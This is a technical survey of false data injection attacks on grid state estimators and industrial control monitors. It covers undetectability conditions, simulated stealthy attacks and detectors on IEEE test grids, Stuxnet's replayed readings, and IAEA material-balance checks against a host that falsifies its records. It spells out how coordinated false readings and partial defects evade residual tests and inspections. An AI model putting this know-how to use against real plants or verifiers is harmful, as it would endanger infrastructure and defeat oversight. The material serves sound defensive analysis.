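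Suppose a water tank loses a tenth of its contents each minute and receives 10 litres a minute, so it settles at 100 litres. A static monitor with one level sensor would accept any reading, because it has no other measurement to compare it with. A dynamic monitor that has just received a reading of 100 litres would reject a jump to 120. An attacker who controls only the sensor could evade the dynamic monitor by reporting 20 litres too many from the first reading, but the false excess would have to shrink by a tenth each minute, as a real one would, to 18 litres after one minute, 16.2 after two and about 2.4 after twenty.

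To sustain the deception, the attacker also has to interfere with the tank. If they drain 2 litres a minute, the true level falls to 98, then 96.2, and eventually to 80. Adding 2, then 3.8, and eventually 20 to the readings keeps the display at 100. This is a simple case of the covert attack that the control engineer Roy Smith described. The attacker runs a model of the plant, works out how their interference changes each reading, and subtracts that effect from the reading before the operator sees it. The model has to be accurate. An attacker who believed the tank lost a fifth of its contents each minute would eventually add only 10 litres to the readings, and the displayed level would sink to 90.

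Pasqualetti and colleagues give a general rule for the number of points an attacker must control. An undetectable attack on k points exists if and only if, for some number s and some nonzero state x, (sI − A)x and Cx have k nonzero entries in total. The nonzero entries of (sI − A)x show where the attacker must force the process, and those of Cx show which readings to falsify. The number s is the factor by which the deception grows or shrinks in each one-minute step. For the tank, A is 0.9. An attacker who controls only the sensor is limited to s = 0.9, which makes (sI − A)x zero, so the deception fades. To make it persist, with s = 1, the attacker must also control the drain.

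An operator can change the inflow at random and watch whether the level responds. This exposes a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back old readings while interfering with the process. It doesn't expose the covert attack, because the genuine response still reaches the display and the attacker's correction depends only on the drain. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in a linear system, secret test signals of this kind never remove the possibility of an undetectable attack, and they note that random noise in the process doesn't either.

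Dynamic checks can nevertheless reduce the number of trusted meters an operator needs. If two tanks drain into each other, for instance, changes in the level of one reveal the level of the other. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) concludes that in grids a dynamic detector does better than a static one and may need fewer measurements. Conventional control centres can make little use of this because, as Sandberg and colleagues note, SCADA readings arrive too seldom to show how the grid moves between steady states. *From control system security indices to attack identifiability* (Sandberg and Teixeira, 2016) extends the security index to dynamic systems with outside disturbances.

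### Why recovery fails at half the sensors

Detecting that some readings are false is easier than working out the true state from the rest. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) ask how many corrupted sensors an operator can tolerate without knowing which ones they are. They allow false values of any size but assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, because taking over new ones is slow compared with the estimation. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) also assumes a fixed set of attacked sensors.

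Fawzi and colleagues prove that an operator can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if every pair of different states would, at some time, produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose two states differ in the readings of only 2q sensors. If the system is in the first state, the attacker can make q of those sensors show what they would in the second. If it is in the second state, the attacker can make the other q show what they would in the first. The readings are identical in both cases, so no calculation can tell the two states apart.

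A difference can show up in at most p sensors, the total number, so q must be less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues also show that almost every choice of A and C reaches this limit once the operator has collected n successive sets of readings. Further sets don't raise the limit.

For a single set of readings, the condition depends on the smallest number of meters an attacker must falsify to go undetected. That number is two in the three-meter triangle, so the operator can detect one false meter but can't tell which it is. In the six-meter triangle it is five, so the operator can detect up to four false meters and correct up to two.

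Three false meters out of six are enough to mislead even a careful operator. Suppose the attacker raises the P13 and P23 readings by 0.3 each and makes bus 3 appear to consume 1.4 instead of 0.8, while P12 and the power readings at buses 1 and 2 remain genuine. The false state then agrees with four of the six readings, while the true state agrees with only three. The best possible decoder in the analysis of Fawzi and colleagues looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain the data, so it would treat the two genuine meters at buses 1 and 2 as corrupted and accept the false state.

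*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* has a more general result with the same factor of two. Attackers at k points can escape identification if and only if some undetectable attack uses at most 2k points, where a point can be a sensor or a part of the process. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the state when the attacker can corrupt limited numbers of both sensors and actuators, the devices that carry out control commands.

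The half-of-sensors limit applies to an operator who doesn't know which sensors are uncompromised. If the operator knows that two line meters in the six-meter triangle are genuine, those two determine the state even if the other four are all false.

### Knowing which states are likely

Most of these proofs treat every state as possible. Fawzi and colleagues remark that an operator could exclude physically impossible states, such as those in which a quantity that can't be negative is below zero. To stay hidden, false data would then have to lead to one of the remaining states. Exact knowledge limits the attacker more. For example, Hug and Giampapa describe buses without generation or demand, where the known power balance works like a trusted meter.

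Usually the operator has only a rough idea of which states are likely. *On Malicious Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Kosut et al., 2010) takes a Bayesian approach, representing this idea as a probability distribution over states, and proposes a detector based on the generalized likelihood ratio test. This test compares how well the data fit the assumption of no attack with how well they fit the attack that would best explain them. The attacker faces a trade-off, because a false state farther from the truth does more damage to the estimate but also tends to be less likely under the operator's distribution.

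Suppose the angle at bus 3 of the triangle has averaged −0.05 in past records, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The false value of −0.08 used earlier is three standard deviations from that average. If the angle is normally distributed, true values are at least that far away about 0.3% of the time. A false value of −0.06 is one standard deviation away, and true values are at least that far away about a third of the time.

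Prior knowledge helps detect an attack only when the false state is less usual than the true one. Suppose demand at bus 3 has surged and the angle is −0.08, and an attacker tries to hide the surge by shifting the readings to imply −0.05. Under the operator's distribution, the false readings are far more likely than the genuine ones would have been. An attacker hiding something unusual will normally want the readings to look ordinary, so prior knowledge of ordinary conditions can't expose the attack.

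### When the attacker controls every reading

If k equals m, the attacker controls every meter and can use any c. The attacker can choose an acceptable state and report the readings it would produce, including the right amount of random noise. If the attacker knows the measurement model and the noise well enough, these false readings have the same probability distribution as genuine readings from that state. Any passive test, meaning one that examines only the readings it receives, must then raise the alarm equally often for both. If it raises a false alarm for 5% of genuine readings from that state, it detects 5% of the attacks. This holds even if the test uses nonlinear equations, a longer record or machine learning.

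The same is true of dynamic checks once the attacker also reports the inputs to the process. In the tank example, the operator knew independently that 10 litres a minute were flowing in. Suppose instead that the owner reports the inflow, and secretly takes in 12 litres a minute, so that the tank settles at 120, while reporting an inflow of 10 and a level of 100. The reported values fit the model at every moment, and the owner doesn't need to add a drain or otherwise interfere with the tank. The water company's own meter would show 17,280 litres a day, while the owner's figures imply 14,400, but the operator can't calculate the true total from the owner's reports.

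## Simulated attacks and detectors on test grids

The proofs establish which sets of meters are enough to hide a false state, but not how often an attacker who gains control of part of a realistic network would have such a set, or whether someone without the operator's model could use it. Researchers study both questions on the IEEE test systems, a family of published network models. Liu and colleagues used five of them, with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. The four smaller ones represent parts of the American Electric Power network in the early 1960s, and an IEEE task force developed the largest in 1993.

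### How many meters an attack takes

For each network, Liu and colleagues took H from MATPOWER, a standard package for power-flow calculations. They used the linear model, with power readings at every bus and on every line. They counted an attempt as successful if the attacker could inject errors of exactly the form Hc using only the meters within reach. The theorem guarantees that such readings pass, so these experiments measure how much access an attack needs, not how well a detector performs.

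The outcome of a simulated attack depends on the attacker's goal and on how the meters are chosen. A random attack aims to cause any error in the state estimate, while a targeted attack aims to cause a particular one, sometimes without changing any other state quantity. Liu and colleagues simulated attackers who had access to a randomly selected set of meters and attackers who could choose their meters.

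| Attack | Meters | 118 buses, 490 meters | 300 buses, 1,122 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn by lot | Works about 10% of the time with 30% of meters, almost always above 60% | Works about 60% of the time with 30% of meters, almost always above 40% |
| Targeted, other quantities free to move | Drawn by lot | Works more than 60% of the time above 70% of meters | Works more than 60% of the time above 70% of meters |
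| Targeted, other quantities fixed | Drawn by lot | 350 meters expose 8 to 11 quantities | 700 meters expose 13 to 16 quantities |
| Random | Chosen | 4 meters | 4 meters |
| Targeted at one quantity, others fixed | Chosen | Median about 10, always under 35 | Median about 10, always under 40 |

In the 300-bus network, attackers who controlled arbitrary sets of meters succeeded with well under the three quarters of meters that would guarantee success. A large grid allows many undetectable attacks that require changing only a few meters, and a random set of meters often includes all those needed for one such attack.

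An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify needs few of them because of the grid's layout. The 300-bus network has 1,122 readings, one for each bus and one for each end of its 411 lines. Shifting the angle at a single bus changes the reading there, one reading at each neighbouring bus, and two readings on each connecting line. The attacker must therefore falsify 1 + 3d readings for a bus with d neighbours, or 4 for a bus at the end of a single line and 10 for a bus with three neighbours. When other quantities were allowed to change, 27 meters were enough for any single target in this network. Setting ten quantities at once while keeping the rest fixed took between 55 and 140 meters.

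An exact attack almost never existed when the attacker controlled fewer than a tenth of the meters, chosen at random. Liu and colleagues then tested the generalized attack, which uses the error that the threshold tolerates. When the attacker controlled a tenth of the meters and could use a tenth of the threshold, the largest possible error averaged 0.7 or less for every state quantity in the 118-bus network. In the 300-bus network, the average was 2 or less for about 90% of the quantities but reached 8.5 for a few. The meter weights were random and the threshold was arbitrarily set to 100, so these figures can be used to compare the two networks but not to predict the error on a real grid.

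### Attackers who learn the grid from its readings

All these simulated attackers know H. Later studies give the attacker only a record of past readings, which an attacker could realistically steal or buy. Xiao and Weng point out that utilities increasingly send measurement data to outside analytics platforms. In the linear model, principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, can find the flat surface of consistent readings if the record is large enough.

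Xiao and Weng study the curved surface defined by the full alternating-current equations on six test grids with 14 to 200 buses. They prove that an ordinary autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress readings into a few numbers and reconstruct them, isn't reliable enough for the attacker. It learns to reproduce genuine readings, but nothing constrains its output once someone alters the compressed numbers. In their small example, genuine readings are always squares, so they can't be negative. The encoder takes the cube root and the decoder cubes the result, which reproduces every genuine reading exactly. But a reading of 1 compresses to 1, and shifting that by −2 gives −1, which decodes to a reading of −1 that no state could cause. Xiao and Weng therefore build the general form of the power equations, which is the same for every grid, into their model.

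*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker further. Only some buses have sensors, and the attacker can read and alter only some of those. The attacker has no network map, line data or information about the operator's estimator or detectors. A neural network learns from past readings roughly how power varies with voltage, then generates false readings that resemble normal operation. The tests used the 300-bus network with the full nonlinear equations, a year of hourly demand from PJM (a US grid operator) and synthetic demand at the individual buses.

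Averaged over attackers with 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the sensors, the false readings evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time. They passed the chi-square test in 83% of cases and the largest-normalized-residual test in 86%. By the paper's measure, they distorted the control centre's estimate of where demand lay by 22%. Seven rival attacks mostly achieved either evasion or damage, but not both. On a score that combines the two, the new attack reached 18.7% and the best rival 5.6%.

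These averages include an attacker who controls every deployed sensor, so they may overstate how well more restricted attackers do. Islam and colleagues also say that their method doesn't guarantee physically consistent readings, and that genuine flow readings next to a falsified bus can expose the attack. False data exactly consistent with the grid's physics would pass the chi-square test 95% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Attackers who don't know the grid are therefore easier to detect, though by much less than the caveats in the original papers might suggest.

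### Detectors that look for imperfect copies

An attacker who has to estimate the surface of consistent readings will get it slightly wrong, and a defender can look for the error. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this one loop at a time. The operator knows which lines form each loop but may not know their exact properties. For each loop, the detector uses past readings to work out the weights that make the flows sum to zero, then measures how far the weighted sum of new readings is from zero. It combines the results from all loops into one score.

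The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks that raise an alarm with the share of alarms caused by real attacks. It tested four attacks that an attacker could construct from data. The table shows the range of scores across the four attacks, alongside the scores for a similar detector without the network map and for the ordinary residual test.

| Network | Loop-based detector | Same idea without the map | Residual test |
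|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 44–50% | 30–32% | 28–38% |
| 30 buses | 92–96% | 57–60% | 20–50% |
| 57 buses | 98–99% | 72–76% | 16–19% |
| 118 buses | 99–100% | 94–99% | 66–75% |

The map helps most in the middle-sized grids. The detector is weak in the smallest grid, where a neural network that follows readings over time outscored it on two of the four attacks.

An F1 score doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. A score of 95% could mean the detector caught every attack and one alarm in ten was false, or that it missed one attack in ten and never raised a false alarm. The difference matters because attacks are common in tests but rare in practice. Suppose a fifth of the test samples are attacks, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 2.5% of normal samples. Its F1 score is 95%. On a grid where one set of readings in 10,000 is false, the same detector would raise about 250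 false alarms for every real one. The method also sets its threshold by splitting the observed scores into a normal group and an attacked group, so the operator doesn't set a false-alarm rate in advance.

The loop-based detector can't detect an attack that exactly equals Hc, because such an attack satisfies every loop equation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on the attacker approximating Hc imperfectly. The residual test's score of 66% or more in the 118-bus network also shows that the attacks weren't exact, since exact ones would have raised no more alarms than genuine readings.

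One of the four attacks, which the paper itself proposes, seems to be easier to detect than intended. It subtracts an autoencoder's reconstruction from the current readings and adds a multiple of the difference to the readings. The paper argues that the residual test can't detect this change. But if the reconstruction is good, the difference is mostly meter noise, which lies off the surface of consistent readings, so adding more of it moves the readings farther from that surface. Suppose the triangle's meters show 0.21, 0.49 and 0.31, each 0.01 from the best fit. Adding twice the difference gives 0.23, 0.47 and 0.33, and triples the residual norm from 0.017 to 0.052, above the alarm threshold of 0.039. High scores against this attack are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch attacks that stay on the surface.

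A second detector from the same group, described in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), does not need the network map. It uses a stretch of past readings to find the directions in which genuine readings hardly vary apart from noise, then flags new readings that stray unusually far in those directions. Much of the paper is about preparing the data. Machine-learning pipelines often rescale each meter separately, which tilts the surface of consistent readings, so this detector rescales each whole set of readings by one factor instead.

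Their test attack moves the estimated state by more than 5% while hardly changing the readings. The detector worked at noise levels up to about 0.01 per unit, which they describe as typical of phasor measurement units. In the triangle, that is an error of one megawatt if one unit is 100 megawatts. At noise of 0.08 or more, an attacker could shift the state by 5% unnoticed. When half of the 14-bus network's 20 readings were missing, the F1 score averaged about 0.7. The study reports F1 scores for many attack sizes and noise levels but, like the loop-based study, doesn't report detection and false-alarm rates separately.

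It does state what the detector relies on. An attacker who estimates the surface from t past sets of readings, with meter noise σ, produces a falsehood whose inconsistent part is proportional to

(σ / √t) × the size of the falsehood

The inconsistent part halves when the record is four times as long and doubles when the falsehood is twice as large. The paper concludes that the attacker needs a more precise estimate than the defender does. If the attacker knows H exactly, however, the inconsistent part is zero, so the defender has no inconsistency to detect.

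### Defences that depend on a secret

Some detectors classify readings with a neural network trained on examples of normal and false data. An attacker who has a copy of the network can search for false readings that it accepts as normal. In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) try to stop this by attaching extra numbers to each set of readings before the network sees it. They draw these numbers at random from the past distributions of readings that matter little to the classification. The attacker knows the network and its training data but not the extra numbers, so false readings tailored to the network tend to be detected.

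The classifier was trained on 40,000 samples from simulated networks, half of them false, and then tested on 1,000 false samples designed to evade it. With padding, it detected 92.0% to 96.1% of them, depending on the network, compared with 30.4% to 40.0% without. Including such samples in the training data, a common alternative, raised detection to only 58.7% to 64.4%. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as negligible but gives no false-alarm rate.

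Padding with zeros did about as well as random padding, detecting 93.1% to 95.0%, and did slightly better in two of the four networks. Randomness therefore added little against these attackers. Riya and colleagues prefer random padding because an attacker could learn about the zeros and adjust for them, but they leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

Their mathematical explanation is also doubtful. They represent the padding as extra columns of H and argue that an attack Hc built from the original H would no longer pass the residual test. But adding columns to H can only enlarge the set of readings that some state could explain, so every such attack would still pass. The improvement must come from the classifier, which looks for unusual patterns, rather than from a stricter physical consistency test.

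Moving target defence puts the secret into the grid itself. The operator deliberately changes the electrical properties of some lines, so that an attacker's knowledge of H goes out of date. An example in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* shows the principle on the same triangle. If the reactance of line 1–2 falls by half, the loop equation changes from P12 + P23 = P13 to

½P12 + P23 = P13

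With generation and demand unchanged, the true flows P12, P13 and P23 change from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.24, 0.46 and 0.34. The operator has to update the estimator at the same time, because these genuine readings would trigger the alarm under the old equation. An attacker who still uses the old model and wants to shift the angle at bus 2 adds 0.2 to P12 and subtracts 0.2 from P23. The altered readings miss the new equation by 0.1, which gives a residual norm of 0.067 and triggers the alarm.

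The earlier attack on bus 3 still works because it adds 0.3 to both P13 and P23, so the new equation balances as well as the old one did. The operator would have to change line 1–3 or 2–3 to expose it, but some other attack would then survive. The old and new sets of consistent readings each have n dimensions in an m-dimensional space, so they share at least 2n − m dimensions, which is one in the triangle, where n = 2 and m = 3. Blocking every old attack therefore requires at least twice as many readings as state quantities, and even that isn't always enough. At a bus on the end of a single line, the four-meter attack passes whatever the line's reactance is, because any flow along that line is consistent with some angle.

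An attacker who can read the genuine meters can also work out the new line properties. If the attacker knows that line 1–2 has changed, they can calculate the new factor as (P13 − P23)/P12 = (0.46 − 0.34)/0.24 = ½. Meter noise makes this estimate less accurate, but averaging repeated readings reduces the error. The operator therefore has to change the lines again before the attacker can relearn their properties. Li and colleagues use the example to explain when a detector needs retraining. They don't test it as a defence, so they report no detection or false-alarm rate for it.

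### What the test grids leave out

The detector studies add independent, normally distributed noise to simulated readings. The loop-based study used a standard deviation of 0.02 per unit and the null-space study used 0.005, and both sets of results depend strongly on this value. Real meters can also read slightly high for years, and the operator's line data may be out of date. In either case, genuine readings no longer fit H exactly, and the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid constant alarms, which gives a generalized attack more room to go undetected.

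The loop-based detector also needs a correct network map. If a breaker opens on line 2–3 of the triangle, the loop no longer exists and the detector loses its only equation. Missing readings have a similar effect. Li and colleagues note that an attack confined to one loop is undetectable when that loop lacks a reading.

The choice of attacks limits the results more than either of these. Each study tested a detector against a chosen set of attacks, and a high score against those doesn't carry over to an attacker who avoids their shared weakness. An attacker who knows H exactly can do this against the loop-based and null-space detectors, and Liu and colleagues had already described that attacker in 2009.

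### Which defences work against a host

A host has different knowledge and access from the simulated outside attackers. The defences can be grouped by what an attacker must lack for them to work.

| Defence | What the attacker must lack | Against a host that controls every reading |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-based detector | An exact model of consistent readings | Fails if the host knows its own facility well |
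| Null-space detector | An exact model of consistent readings | Fails for the same reason |
| Random padding | The added numbers | The secret can hold, but ordinary-looking readings still pass |
| Moving target defence | The new physical properties | Fails if the host makes the change or can measure it |
| Protected meters | Access to those meters | Works as far as the meters really are beyond the host's control |

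The detectors that look for imperfect copies are still somewhat useful if the host doesn't fully understand its own equipment. But the host can record genuine readings for as long as it likes and run experiments on the facility to fill the gaps in its model. A longer record reduces the inconsistency that these detectors look for, according to the formula in the null-space study.

Random padding is the one secret in the table that a verifier could keep, since it exists only in the verifier's software. It prevents the host from tailoring readings to the quirks of one classifier, but not from reporting the readings of an ordinary, permitted state.

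A moving-target defense works less well against the host than against an outsider. The verifier would have to alter the equipment either with the host's cooperation or without the host noticing. The genuine sensor readings would then show the host what had changed, so it could work out the new model before reporting anything.

The simulations are of little help in assessing the remaining option, protected meters, because they specify in advance which sensors the attacker can alter. Any other sensor stays genuine in the simulation, however valuable it would be to corrupt, whereas on a real site someone has to keep it secure.

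## Laboratory control systems, real incidents and nuclear inspections

The simulated attacks in the previous section targeted estimators and detectors that researchers had programmed themselves. A control centre normally buys its estimator as part of a commercial package, which solves the nonlinear equations and may react to strange readings in ways the textbook formulas don't predict. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested whether a hidden attack also works on such software.

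The software came with a virtual network of 14 substations and 27 buses. Its estimator used the full alternating-current equations and looked for bad data using the largest normalized residual. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a crude linear model that assumed every voltage was nominal and every angle was zero, and ignored line resistance and the grid's current state. The target was the power flow on a line between two substations. Its nominal value was 260 megawatts and its true reading was −14.8 megawatts, with the minus sign indicating direction.

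The attacker had to change seven readings from five substations to move that reading without raising the residual in the linear model. The software raised no bad-data alarm for any shift up to 150 megawatts. The table shows how else the software responded as the false shift grew.

| Shift added to the target (MW) | Contingency warnings | False reading (MW) | Software's estimate (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
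| None | 2 | −14.8 | −14.8 |
| 50 | 2 | 35.2 | 36.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| 150 | 27 | 135.2 | 137.5 |
| 200 | – | 185.2 | No solution |

When the researchers falsified the target reading alone, the software accepted errors of up to 20 megawatts. It flagged and discarded readings with errors above 30 megawatts. The coordinated attack therefore hid an error at least five times as large, more than half of the line's nominal value, even though the attacker's model was wrong in several known ways.

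The attack did have visible effects. Contingency warnings rose from 2 to 27. These come from a separate program that uses the estimated state to calculate what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. The increase might make an operator suspicious or prompt an unnecessary and harmful correction. Another falsified reading had to change by almost three times as much as the target. At a shift of 150 megawatts, it had to rise from 40 to about 452 megawatts, which someone who knew that part of the grid could well have noticed. At 200 megawatts, the estimator found no solution. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a possible reason is that the linear model ignores each line's maximum possible flow. In the triangle used earlier, a line with a coefficient of 10 can carry at most 10 units, whatever the angle, so no state fits a higher reading.

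Teixeira and colleagues also calculated the security index of each reading, which is the smallest number of readings an attacker must change together to hide a change in that one. About a third of the readings had an index of 3 or 4, and another third had an index between 6 and 10. The rest had an index above 20 or were impossible to falsify undetected, because the software treated some physical facts as exact. Adding every possible meter raised the indices, but an attacker could still falsify all the same readings without being detected.

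One commercial estimator accepted a large, coordinated set of false values in the experiment, but the researchers edited those values directly in the software's database, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could deliver them. They tested only one target line at one operating point. They also say that an attacker with such detailed knowledge and access to several substations could probably do worse things to the grid than deceive its estimator.

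### How far a hidden attack can push a process

Factories and water plants can use dynamic monitors, which compare each new reading with what a model predicts from earlier readings and the commands sent to pumps and valves. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the alarm threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so they instead measure how much damage the attacker can do per unit of time. They compare this with the average time between false alarms, since an operator can always limit the damage by accepting more false alarms.

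This is a harder test than the fixed sets of attacks in the detector studies. In their first experiments, the researchers sent false acidity readings to the controller of a room-sized water treatment plant and, separately, made a pump ignore its commands. A monitor with a simple linear model caught both attacks and every random attack they tried. The same kind of model did much worse once the attacker adapted to it.

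Much depends on whether the monitor remembers past deviations. A stateless test looks at each residual r separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ. A stateful test keeps a running total, such as

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds its threshold. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the total stays near zero unless deviations persist.

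Suppose both thresholds are 5, δ is 1, and each prediction starts from the last reported reading. Ignoring noise, an attacker facing the stateless test can add a false 5 at every step, so the reading is off by 50 after ten steps. Against the stateful test, the attacker can add 6 at the first step, which brings the test's running total to the threshold, and then only 1 per step, so the reading is off by 15 after ten steps. The researchers set the thresholds so that both tests had the same average time between false alarms, and the stateful test still allowed less damage in nearly all their comparisons. Most earlier studies they surveyed had used stateless tests.

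They applied this to a tank in the water plant. The controller shuts the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1, so an attacker has to get the reported level 0.3 metres below the true one. The attacker did this by making the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. With a stateless test, the operator could prevent an overflow only by setting the threshold so low that false alarms became frequent. With the stateful test, the operator could prevent it with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is a rough estimate, because it is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

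The acidity of the water was harder to protect. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filters, and a hidden attacker could reach that level in less than three minutes against a linear model. The best nonlinear model increased that time to more than five minutes. None of the models could stop the pH from falling below 5 if the attack lasted long enough, so a better model mainly gave the operator more time to notice the attack by other means.

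Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic from a working water utility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. They couldn't attack it, so they calculated what a hidden attacker could have done to the recorded signals. The attacker could change a signal less without being detected when it was predicted from both its own past and a closely related signal than when it was predicted from its own past alone. This assumes the attacker controls only one of the two signals.

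A simulation of grid frequency control compared attacks on sensors with attacks on actuators. An attacker who falsifies a sensor reading knows exactly which value the monitor will accept, while one who interferes with an actuator has to predict how the process will respond. In the simulation, a controller that corrects for accumulated past errors eventually cancelled the actuator interference but did not change the lasting effect of false sensor readings.

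All these limits hold only if some genuine information reaches the monitor. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant into any state, as the earlier proofs about undetectable attacks over time imply. Their measure of damage also assumes that the attack starts from a known, honest state and moves away from it gradually, so it does not apply to a host that misreports from the first day.

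### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian outages

The best-known case of operators seeing false readings is Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in June 2010. It infected at least 14 industrial sites in Iran, including a uranium enrichment plant, according to El Mrabet and Ranganathan. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes, by changing their speed. An earlier version closed valves to build up gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a security analyst who took the code apart, found that this earlier version first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop during the attack, so operators in the control room saw a plant running normally.

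An attacker who replays recorded readings needs no model of the plant. The readings in Stuxnet's replay came from real equipment, so they were consistent with one another and contained real sensor noise. A monitor that kept a long enough record could have detected the same noise repeating every 21 seconds, and an independent pressure gauge would have given a different reading from the operators' screens. Stuxnet is proof that attackers have falsified the operators' view of a real industrial process, but it provides little evidence of how well a residual test would have detected the replay, because public accounts don't describe the plant running one.

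In December 2015, an attack on Ukrainian electricity companies cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. The attackers gained remote control of the companies' operating software and used it to open circuit breakers. They also disabled communication equipment and erased computers, which left the control rooms without data and slowed the recovery. The public investigations don't describe the attackers replacing meter readings with consistent false ones to deceive a state estimator. A second attack a year later shut down substations that controlled 200 megawatts. Both incidents show that attackers can get into grid control systems, which is one requirement for false data injection, but neither is an example of it.

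No false data injection against the state estimator of a working grid appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful attack would raise no alarm and a company that discovered one might not publish it. Such attacks are also likely to be rare, because attackers who want a blackout and already control the breakers can just open them. Their rarity on grids is a poor guide to what a host with something to hide would do, because the host needs the facility to keep running and look normal.

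### When the host keeps the books

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with hosts of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. The host is the plant's operator and the state behind it. They weigh the material and keep the accounts, and the inspectors verify them.

The basic check is a material balance. The inspectors divide a plant into areas and look at everything that entered or left an area between two stocktakings. The glossary of safeguards terms published by the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as

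MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock found at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

Suppose an area begins with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 40, so its book inventory is 110. If the host has secretly removed 8 kilograms and reports the true remaining stock of 102, the MUF is 8. If it reports 110 instead, the MUF is zero and the books balance.

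In the terms used for grids, the balance is a consistency check with a redundancy of one, because any three of its four readings determine the fourth. A host that writes down all four can always make them agree. But measurement error normally produces a small discrepancy in a plant that handles powders and liquids, and a long series of MUFs at exactly zero would look odd, so the host would be wise to leave one.

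The balance does constrain a host that reports its measurements honestly. That host must rely on measurement error to hide the loss, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. Inspectors compare the MUF with its standard deviation, σ_MUF, which they calculate from the errors of all the measurements. The IAEA expects a relative standard deviation of 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. If the 1% applies to the 150 kilograms in the example, σ_MUF is 1.5 kilograms and a loss of 8 kilograms stands out. In a plant that handles 5,000 kilograms, σ_MUF would be 50 kilograms, and the same loss would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

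### Remeasuring items at random

A host that reports 110 kilograms when only 102 are present is using what the IAEA calls diversion into D. Inspectors can detect the false report only by measuring the material themselves.

Suppose the host declares the stock as 110 containers of one kilogram each, and 8 of them are empty. The inspectors pick 20 at random and measure them. They miss the fraud only if all 8 empty containers are among the 90 they leave alone. The chance of that is

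(90/110) × (89/109) × … × (83/103) ≈ 0.19

so they find at least one empty container with a probability of about 81%. To plan an inspection, the IAEA works backwards from the risk it is willing to take:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number of items the host would have to falsify to obtain the amount in question, β is the accepted chance of missing them all, and n is the sample size, rounded up. To keep the chance of missing all 8 empty containers to 5%, the inspectors have to measure 35 containers.

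The host can respond by taking a little material from each of many containers. The sample is then more likely to include a falsified container, but the instrument is less likely to detect the missing material.

| How the host takes 8 kg | False containers | Chance that 20 random picks include one | What the instrument has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empties 8 containers | 8 | 81% | Everything missing |
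| Takes half from each of 16 | 16 | 97% | Half missing |
| Takes 73 grams from each | 110 | 100% | 7% missing |

The IAEA calls these gross, partial and bias defects, and it divides the sample among instruments of different accuracy to detect all three. Averaging over many containers can reveal a small shortfall that one measurement would miss, but only to the extent that the errors are random. If the inspectors' instrument always reads 7% high, repeating the measurement won't expose the missing 73 grams.

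### Combining the inspectors' figures with the host's

Inspectors can also use their sample to estimate how much is missing in total. They add up the differences between the declared and measured amounts for the sampled items and scale the total up to the whole stock. If two of the 20 containers are empty, the estimated shortfall is 2 × 110/20, or 11 kilograms. The average estimate over all possible samples equals the true shortfall of 8 kilograms.

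The D statistic adds up these scaled-up differences for the whole balance, giving each the sign that its term has in the MUF equation. If the host overstates the ending stock by 8 kilograms, for example, D is −8. Subtracting D from the MUF gives the MUF that the inspectors would have calculated from their own measurements. The next table shows the result for three ways of reporting the same theft, ignoring measurement and sampling error.

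| Ending stock the host declares (kg) | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, the true amount | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 106 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| 110, the full book inventory | 0 | −8 | 8 |

The host can choose how to divide the loss between an honest discrepancy and a false record, perhaps to keep each part below its own alarm level. MUF − D doesn't depend on that choice. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* describes a test based on MUF − D as optimal for a single inventory period under appropriate assumptions, but it isn't the best method in every comparison. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* reports that a likelihood-ratio test does better than a test of D and MUF as a pair when the host both removes material and falsifies the records.

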